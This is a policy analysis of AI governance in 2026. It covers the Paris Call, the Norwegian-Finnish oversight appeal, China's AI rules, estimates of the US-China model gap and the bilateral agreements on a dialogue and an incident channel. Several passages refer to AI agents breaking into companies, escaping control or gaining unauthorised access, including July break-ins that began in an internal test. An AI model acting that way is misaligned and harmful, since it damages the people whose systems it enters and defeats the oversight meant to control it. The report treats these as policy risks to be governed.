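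Since the leading frontier companies are American, Macron's worry about private actors is in practice largely a worry about the United States. It leads him to support both building models at home and having a country's own experts inspect the models it buys, two policies that Trump treats as opposed. Each makes a country less dependent on foreign suppliers.

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The heads of state or government of Canada, Japan, Norway, Britain and several other countries took part, as did the US Treasury secretary and executives from seven AI companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the resulting Paris Call for AI security, in which developers undertook to

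- report publicly on the known capabilities, limits and risks of their systems;
- let qualified independent experts evaluate them;
- set up mechanisms for shutting them off.

The participants also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared repository and to improve early warnings about serious incidents, including loss of control. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, even when it crosses borders.

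This is far more specific than the February 2025 text, but it is still voluntary. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement mentions neither a timetable nor penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange on risks but stressed that states might monitor models in different ways. That reservation would let Japan cooperate without promising to copy another country's rules.

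Britain's delay in regulating AI has had little to do with China. Labour's election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by December 2025. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece by a supporter of such a law, blamed "competing priorities".

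Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, spoke at the UN a few hours after Trump had promised there to encourage AI and "not rein it in". Burnham said that decisions about frontier AI were "too important to be left to chance" and that people should heed industry insiders' warnings of an existential risk. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, which he wants to pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. British officials have also told AI companies that they expect full visibility over new models and may legislate to get it, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

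Yet Burnham did not sign the call for international oversight that Norway and Finland had launched the day before. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thought he should have. Jones attributed the refusal partly to Britain's special access to American models through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. That access gives Britain a reason to stay aligned with the United States. If he is right, Britain held back because of this access, and its decision did not depend on a claim about a rival's conduct.

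Burnham has since moved closer to the signatories. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. At the end of the month, Burnham warned that AI could develop faster than people can control it, as PoliticsHome reported in *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026).

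### Limits because of the race

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched their appeal in New York on 21 September, three days before Trump received Xi. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 first signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including Mark Carney of Canada, Friedrich Merz of Germany, Anthony Albanese of Australia, Lawrence Wong of Singapore and William Ruto of Kenya.

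The signatories called on companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross a threshold. According to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation.

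Stubb, like Trump, starts from the rivalry between China and the United States. He told Politico he thinks guardrails "will be in the interest of both sides." DCNews carries the interview in Romanian in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. His claim is plausible for accidents that neither government wants, such as a swarm of agents breaking into companies in both countries. It is weaker where one side expects to gain from the other's restraint, because a government that thinks it can win may prefer the risk of an accident to a shared limit.

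The text avoids that conflict because it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. It also isn't binding. Governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds, the testing regime and the institution itself, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the first list. Stubb preferred a body within the UN but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea for that reason alone. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20, which both include the United States, would take it up.

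In the general debate that followed, more than 60% of speakers mentioned AI, according to a UN spokesperson cited in News' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres came closest to asking for a slowdown when he called for conditions that would allow "the responsible pacing of AI". The Associated Press reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Boston 25 News) that other countries were anxious not to be left behind while the United States and China raced.

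Lula accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea was more concerned that AI would deepen inequality, and he offered to host a global hub where international organisations, development banks, companies and academics would apply AI to health, food and climate problems. For both men, the important divide is between those who control the technology and everyone else, and an American victory over China would not close it.

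### In front, behind and without a frontier developer

Trump and Putin have both said, in effect, that AI cannot be stopped. Trump fears that a limit on AI would make the United States lose its lead. Russia has no lead, and Putin fears it will have to run its economy on models that foreigners control.

If China did hold back, the part of Trump's case for speed that rests on China would be weaker. Putin and Macron would still want models of their own, and they might invest more, because a pause by American companies would give them a chance to catch up. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to consider third countries even in a bargain between the two of them, though Russia is a distant problem because it is short of computing power.

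Most signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call lead countries with no company near the frontier. Mandatory testing would place little burden on these countries, and Trump could fairly reply that the signatories are asking American companies to accept a burden they don't share. But their countries would also suffer if a model escaped control, and they have no lead to protect that could bias their estimates of the danger. They also have a reason not to press too hard. They insist in the call that oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and countries that build no frontier models get those benefits only if others are willing to supply them.

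## Does China limit its own AI, and how far behind is it?

Trump's remark that China "has no guardrails" is false if a guardrail means a rule AI companies must obey. China has issued more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations since 2021. But most govern the content AI systems produce, and few would stop a company from building a system that could break into computers or escape its developer's control. Trump's claim that China wants AI left "exactly where it is" conflicts with what Xi Jinping asked for throughout 2026, although Xi has not asked anyone to slow down. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about four months to two years.

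### What Xi has asked for

Xi gave the fullest account of his position on 17 July, when he spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the official English version of the speech, calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures "to forestall loss of control" to be constantly improved.

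"Control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech. She finds "loss of control" more telling, because it probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. Xi had used the idea in January about future technologies in general, but the speech was his first known use of it about AI. But Arcesati is not sure that Chinese leaders share foreign safety researchers' fear that a system far more capable than people might pursue its own aims. The day before the speech, an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal seemed to treat human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power.

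Xi used much the same language in Washington. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's published summary of the talks on 24 September. According to the summary, Xi told Trump that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that they should cooperate more closely on it. Trump had announced before the meeting that Beijing agreed with him, so each side publicly claimed the other's agreement. A US official gave the Los Angeles Times an account closer to Beijing's, saying that Xi's public remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology.

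In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for more "communication and coordination" to guard against the safety risks of AI, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Xinhua report in Global Times. His request is compatible with the minimal limits Trump described the same day, but in Xinhua's account neither government commits to any limits.

Xi had already taken this position in the autumn of 2025, when he said at the APEC summit in South Korea that AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction", according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI risk. In May 2026, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should have a "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off". In September, Trump promised that the United States would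 not be putting on brakes.

A weaker version of Trump's claim, that neither government wants to slow AI down, would be about right. In his July speech, Xi did not propose a pause, a cap on model capabilities, a limit on computing power or inspections of Chinese laboratories. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". His plainest objection was to other countries "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Beijing usually describes American export controls. But Xi also wants new laws at home, a larger role for the United Nations and a global framework "at an early date", all of which would change the present situation.

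Chinese specialists had similar reservations about a grand bargain. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collects views from around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. These views help shape the domestic debate but are not official policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and preferred narrow topics, such as exchanges on how to test models and ways to report incidents. She also warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic and that the two governments should agree on red lines for its use there.

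Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would accept mutual exchanges on safety but not "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington alone had defined. She also worried that governments would use AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models and the movement of researchers. If Chinese officials think as she does, they will judge a proposal for limits partly by who wrote it.

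### Open models for the developing world

Much of Xi's July speech was about access to AI. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also celebrated the founding in Shanghai of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China had proposed. DW reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Cuba, signed the founding agreement. Xi later proposed a shared open-source community and cloud platform at a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

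This offer depends on Chinese companies' willingness to give their models away. Several of the best Chinese models are "open weight": anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model, called weights or parameters, and then run or modify it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret. Just before the conference, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes such models as a foundation of China's AI diplomacy, because poorer countries can get near-frontier performance at a much lower price.

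Beijing and the companies have other reasons to favor open release. It attracts investors and gives a company exposure that it could hardly buy. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that a company with few chips finds it hard to serve many users and train its next model at the same time. Open release eases this problem because people can run a downloaded model on their own machines. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open models help China hedge against American bans on chip exports, build up its own chip industry and spread Chinese technical standards.

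Releasing a model's weights openly is hard to reconcile with restraint on dangerous capabilities. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can block a user who tries to plan a cyberattack and withdraw the model if it finds a flaw. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and a skilled user can remove many of the safeguards. Beijing's rules on what a chatbot may tell Chinese users have little force once someone abroad has modified the model.

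Chinese officials have started to consider this problem or a similar one. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. The ministry had not yet decided anything, and the mildest option was light registration for basic tools, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). By late October, Beijing had announced new AI export controls. Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China* that these were not the end of open weights.

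Arcesati found it unclear in July whether officials were worried about dangerous models or valuable technology leaking abroad. If they mainly want to protect Chinese know-how, the controls will keep the best models at home without making them safer. The ministry's talks with the three companies are also an example of the guardrail that Douthat described to Trump.

### Strict rules on content

In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and burdensome in the world. The first regulations covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2023 regulation on generative AI affected companies most, because it required a government review before a finished model could be released to the public.

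In China, a company must register its model with the government and screen the data used to train it. Before release, it must also ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive topics, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and the model must give "correct" answers to at least 90% of them. The main purpose of these rules is to keep generative AI within China's existing censorship system, though the inclusion of age discrimination shows that regulators were also concerned about ordinary social harms.

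Regulators enforced the requirement from the start. Some companies waited months for permission, while others saw the demands and moved from generative AI into industrial applications. Officials have since come to understand the technology much better through frequent meetings with companies, and Sheehan thinks this has made enforcement quicker and more reasonable. The volume of approvals suggests that the process has become routine. In the last two months of 2025, the internet regulator announced that 73 more generative AI services had filed, according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird.

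Newer rules cover harms to users. On 10 April 2026 the internet regulator and four other agencies issued a regulation on human-like services, such as AI companions, and it took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the final text as generally softer than the December 2025 draft but stricter on children, who may no longer have AI partners. In the same month China introduced measures on AI ethics and on agents. Zhao (2026), in *China's new AI rules*, sees these measures as part of a move from broad principles to detailed operational rules.

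China has no single AI law. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) describes a "small-incision" method, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each technology or danger as it appears and rely on existing data and cybersecurity laws for the rest. These narrow rules are binding, but the lack of a single law may be one reason an outsider could think China has no guardrails.

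The content tests reveal little about dangerous capabilities. A model could answer every political question as the censors wish and still be very good at finding security flaws in a bank's software. The tests also apply before public release, so they would not have caught anything like the July break-ins, which began in an internal test.

### Few duties on dangerous capabilities

China's main document on the dangers of frontier AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which two bodies under the internet regulator publish. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added loss of control to its list of risks, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. The framework is not binding, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats it as evidence of how Chinese policy specialists think and as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations.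 Version 3.0 had appeared by September 2026, just before Xi's state visit.

Several signs in 2026 suggested that firmer rules might follow:

- In May the national computer emergency response team announced an initiative to test the cybersecurity of AI, with guidance from several agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026).
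- On 29 June a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better systems of AI testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) took this to mean that Beijing was getting ready to decide which models companies may release.
- China's cybersecurity standards committee made the safety of agents one of its priorities for the year, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who chairs a group working on AI safety, urged its members at their first meeting to anticipate frontier risks.

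None of these plans and tests yet forbids a company from training a dangerous model. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's collection that China still focuses on how people use AI and imposes only "modest requirements" on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on.

Chinese developers have taken some safety steps. Concordia AI reported in the autumn of 2026 that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot was restricting offensive cyber use of Kimi, and ByteDance had a new safety department. The companies set these controls themselves and can drop them when a competitor moves faster. Concordia AI, which also tracks the risks of frontier models, found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

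Enforcement is therefore uneven. A company cannot launch a product that fails the content test, so the government rarely needs to punish anyone. No comparable test exists for hacking skills or help with biological weapons, but officials already examine every public chatbot and could add such tests quickly. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects them to, and she also expects stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

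Lu suggests that the tone changed because Chinese models improved. Officials saw the safety of the models themselves as a distant concern when China was far behind, and paid more attention as its models approached the frontier. She leaves open whether they are sincerely concerned or seeking international credibility. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, where Sheehan works, describe a cycle in which China shifts between control and growth depending on how it views its own technological and economic position. Both accounts imply that China's present rules are a poor guide to what it would accept once it believed it had caught up with the United States.

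Sheehan uses China's record to challenge the argument that regulation means falling behind. In mid-2023, when the generative AI rules took effect, China's best models were already far behind and seemed likely to fall further back. Instead they largely caught up, under heavier rules than any that American lawmakers were seriously considering. He attributes this to China's researchers and large technology companies rather than to regulation, and argues that such fundamentals matter far more than policy.

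His example shows that a country can impose months of delay on its companies and still gain on a competitor. It doesn't show that limits on capability would do as little harm to a country's competitiveness, because China never had any. Delays may also hurt a follower less than a leader, since a follower can learn from what others have already shown to work. Still, Trump's argument is about delay in general, and the one large country that tried pre-release testing on a national scale is still competing.

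### Wide use or superintelligence?

Trump says Xi is "all-in" on AI, and Chinese policy supports that claim if it means using AI everywhere. In his July speech, Xi praised "AI Plus", a government programme to bring AI into the wider economy, and valued the core industries of the smart economy at 1 trillion yuan or more. China aims to enter a new stage of "an intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035, according to a Fudan University text on Xi's position. Xi spoke of "thinking machines" in July but did not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

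Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel in June that China's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model" and that it lay in its many factories, varied industries and cost-conscious business owners (Asia Times, 2026). On his account, American investors bet on a handful of model companies, while Chinese money goes to businesses that install AI in factories and retrain the workers, where every percentage point of improvement in a factory's yield becomes profit.

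Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, has a similar impression of the researchers. According to *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, he believes the Chinese AI community thinks less about recursive self-improvement or when general AI will arrive, and more about practical applications.

Other analysts put more weight on competition. In *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, Chan describes nations struggling over who will shape the century's most consequential technology. Schaefer expects China to compete vigorously but to put development and stability ahead of near-term gains. Moonshot's behaviour fits their view better than Zhu's, because a company interested only in factory software would have little need for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that competes with Anthropic's best.

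The two views are partly compatible because they concern different people. Ministries and local investors may care mostly about factories while a few laboratories try to build the most advanced models, and open models help both groups. The laboratories could also develop dangerous capabilities without aiming for superintelligence. For example, an agent that writes software for an industrial customer can also help write the code for the next model.

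It is unclear whether China emphasises applications by choice. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) examines how the whole industry builds around that shortage. A country in this position would talk about efficient use of AI whatever its long-term aims. If Chinese companies suddenly had as much compute as their American competitors, they might spend it on factory systems or on enormous training runs. Nothing Xi or Zhu said in 2026 settles which. There is good evidence that wide use is China's declared priority, but much weaker evidence that Chinese laboratories would stay out of a race for superintelligence if they had the compute to join it.

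### How large is the gap?

Trump's estimate of the American lead varies. On 26 September he put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people said two, according to CBS News. Six weeks later he told Douthat it was one year. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports a lower figure from a Commerce Department analysis, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, and Britain's AI Security Institute have given shorter estimates.

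| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open models with the frontier | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Performance on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| US Commerce Department (reported May 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Trump (September 2026) | The two countries in general | 1 to 2 years |
| Bessent | Chips | Many years |

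Analysts calculate the gap in months from test scores. They take the Chinese model's current score, find the date when an American model first reached it, and count the months since. If the best American model first reached that score last September and the Chinese model matches it in May, the gap is eight months. The gap also depends on how fast the leader is improving, so it can shrink even when the follower is no closer in ability. If American progress doubled in speed and the shortfall in ability stayed the same, the eight-month gap would shrink to four.

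The measured gap also depends on the test. An average over many subjects can hide a large lead in one of them, and Sheehan cites the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos as a sign that American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year. An estimate of how far open models lag is also only an approximate measure of China's lag. Chinese companies dominate the market for open models, but some Chinese models are closed and may be better or worse than the open ones.

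The estimates also differ partly because they were made at different times. The lead narrows when a Chinese company releases a strong model and widens when an American company responds with its own. The Commerce Department's figure had appeared by May, two months before Kimi K3 was released. In August, according to Chatham House, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index of AI models, behind only two of Anthropic's Claude models. Chan thought it looked "almost as good" as the best American models. Trump gave his estimate of a year or more after all this, and he did not explain how he arrived at it.

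Outsiders can mostly compare only the models that companies have released or let them test, and this can mislead. American developers use their strongest models internally before the public sees them, so their real lead may be larger than the rankings suggest. When OpenAI had to hold back the full release of GPT-5.6, the lead that users could see shrank, but the company still knew how to build the model.

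People also disagree about how much of China's progress is independent. US officials accused Moonshot of distillation, or training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied distilling the model at all. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* considers the accusation technically weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks the dates leave too little time for Fable 5 to have had much effect. The dispute matters for forecasts because a company that depends on copying can come close to the leader but will struggle to pass it, and would slow down if the leader did. A company that makes its own advances could overtake a competitor that paused.

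Bessent's estimate of many years is for chips, which are a separate industry from AI models. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines because the United States has kept the Dutch company ASML from selling them to China since 2019. Washington added a ban on high-end Nvidia processors in October 2022 and widened the restrictions on chipmaking machines a year later. According to Asia Times, Chinese companies reduced the effect on their models by buying second-hand equipment, smuggling chips, renting data centres in Southeast Asia and designing models that need less computation. One technique, called mixture of experts, sends each question to a small group of specialised parts of the model, so most of the model stays idle. Another, sparse attention, makes the model process mainly the most relevant passages of a text.

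China can therefore be far behind in chips but only slightly behind in models, at least for a while. But the supply of chips limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve, and would limit how many AI agents it could put to work on the next model. If progress comes to depend mainly on such agents, the gap in chips could widen the gap in models. Sheehan thinks American companies' far greater access to capital and computing power already shifts the advantage back to them, whatever rules either government adopts.

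## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI?

By the time Trump left Shenzhen in November 2026, the two governments had put three points about AI in writing: people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, officials should meet to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and each government should be able to reach the other through a dedicated channel after an AI incident. None of this requires a company in either country to test, delay or withhold a model. The only source for a fourth understanding, that people must take part in major military decisions, is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

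After a meeting between leaders, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout. The two governments probably agreed on any point that appears in both readouts. A point that appears in only one may be something the publishing government wanted or thought it had heard.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Claimed by one side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | In writing: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | In writing: the same point | Nothing of substance |
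| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI in the fact sheet; Bessent spoke of a "protocol" | A spokesman confirmed a dialogue between governments | The protocol |
| Washington, September 2026 | In writing: a dialogue, an incident channel and the term "super intelligence" | In writing: a dialogue and an incident channel, both for "AI" | The agreed term |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent, on television: humans involved in major military decisions | In state media: AI should remain under human control | The military pledge |

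### Lima: one sentence on nuclear weapons

President Joe Biden and Xi authorised talks on AI risk when they met in Woodside, California, in 2023, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that American hopes collapsed quickly (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The Chinese delegates treated the worry about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

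In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution analysis, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, who talked about politics and trade. But Beijing may have chosen those officials because it already saw the subject as political, in which case better-matched delegations would not have helped much.

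Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording is from the White House statement, and the official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China had never said this before, according to an NPR report carried by KIOS, *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). At the same meeting Xi attacked American export controls as "small yard, high fences", so the two leaders made the pledge despite the quarrel that had derailed the Geneva talks.

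The pledge, as published, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Some later descriptions are broader, such as the Los Angeles Times's statement that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the published wording, an AI system could still analyze radar data, assess whether missiles were incoming and rank the possible responses. A president with a few minutes to decide would technically be in control but might have little to go on except the system's recommendation.

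### Beijing: a dialogue the fact sheet left out

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found it uninterested. The administration became interested after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Shortly before Trump flew to Beijing in May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not decided what form it should take.

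The fact sheet issued after that summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods and the return of American poultry to the Chinese market. It doesn't mention AI. The omission is only weak evidence that AI mattered little in the talks, since the White House wrote the document to advertise deals for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' summaries and found that both claimed "stability", but that Washington consistently presented a package of deals while Beijing presented a doctrine.

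The public therefore learned about the AI discussions from individual officials. Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

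Beijing confirmed the dialogue, which only requires officials to meet. A protocol would go further and set out what each government must do. This protocol would also have been awkward for China, because criminal gangs can use Chinese companies' open-weight models as easily as anyone else can.

### Washington: the same promises under two names

Planning for the dialogue took all summer. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that the first AI talks of Trump's presidency would probably take place before Xi's visit in September. The talks took place the weekend before the summit, when the two countries' trade negotiators met in the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them "candid, in-depth and constructive", diplomatic language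 that gives almost no detail. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue.

According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" and said the follow-up would continue under the same mechanism. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had instead recommended regular contact between technical specialists, with export controls kept off the agenda. The trade talks already have senior officials and a schedule, which a new body might have taken a year to acquire. But the officials who discuss AI accidents there also bargain over tariffs, so either side could make progress on safety conditional on a trade concession.

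After the summit, both governments announced the same two agreements. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries founded a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for officials to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry's text is nearly identical but uses "AI" throughout, according to AFP's comparison in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) put it in November.

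The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected Washington's wording, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. China continued to use its own term. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows how the White House can report a polite Chinese response as agreement, which matters more when the subject is a military pledge.

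According to CBS News, the Chinese readout also mentions a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. The memorandum could be as useful as the AI channel in a crisis caused by military software, because officers from the two sides would need to speak to each other.

#### What the incident channel would need

Neither government has published a definition of an "incident". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP he wanted to know who would speak for each side.

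Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described different kinds of incidents that the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected an alert when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. OpenAI's July break-ins would have qualified if one of the victims had been Chinese. Kyle Chan of Brookings set a higher threshold of grave damage to people, property or the economy. His example was an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks and thought both leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

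A low threshold like Triolo's would produce many calls, and officials might stop taking them seriously. With a high threshold, they might learn of an escaped agent only after it had caused damage. The threshold also affects how much each side reveals, since reporting an escape tells the other government something about what the reporting country's models can do. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect such information.

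Triolo also says each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents, because American officials cannot warn Beijing about a break-in that OpenAI has not told them about. Trump agreed to this channel on the same visit for which he announced that he wanted AI left "exactly where it is". If Triolo is right, the channel cannot work properly unless Washington imposes at least one new duty on American companies.

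Even a prompt call might not calm a crisis. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it would be unclear how one government could assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. A real attacker would also claim the intrusion was an accident. The call would still help, because it would give the other side a name, a time and perhaps technical details to compare with its own records.

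#### The November round

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). Her answer is consistent with the commerce ministry running the dialogue.

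Bessent announced more of the agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". United Daily News then reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round and that their teams had been working out the agenda and the list of participants, partly online. That date fits the timetable both governments published in September.

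### Shenzhen: a military pledge on one official's word

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. But VOA did not find the agreement in any of the written statements released after the talks. Rediff compares Bessent's claim with Xinhua's account, in which Xi repeats his general call for human control but does not specifically mention armed forces.

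Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", which would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would not cover the gun. He did not say what makes an operation major. "Involved" is also vague and could mean an officer who approves each target or one who presses a button in the morning and lets the system run all day.

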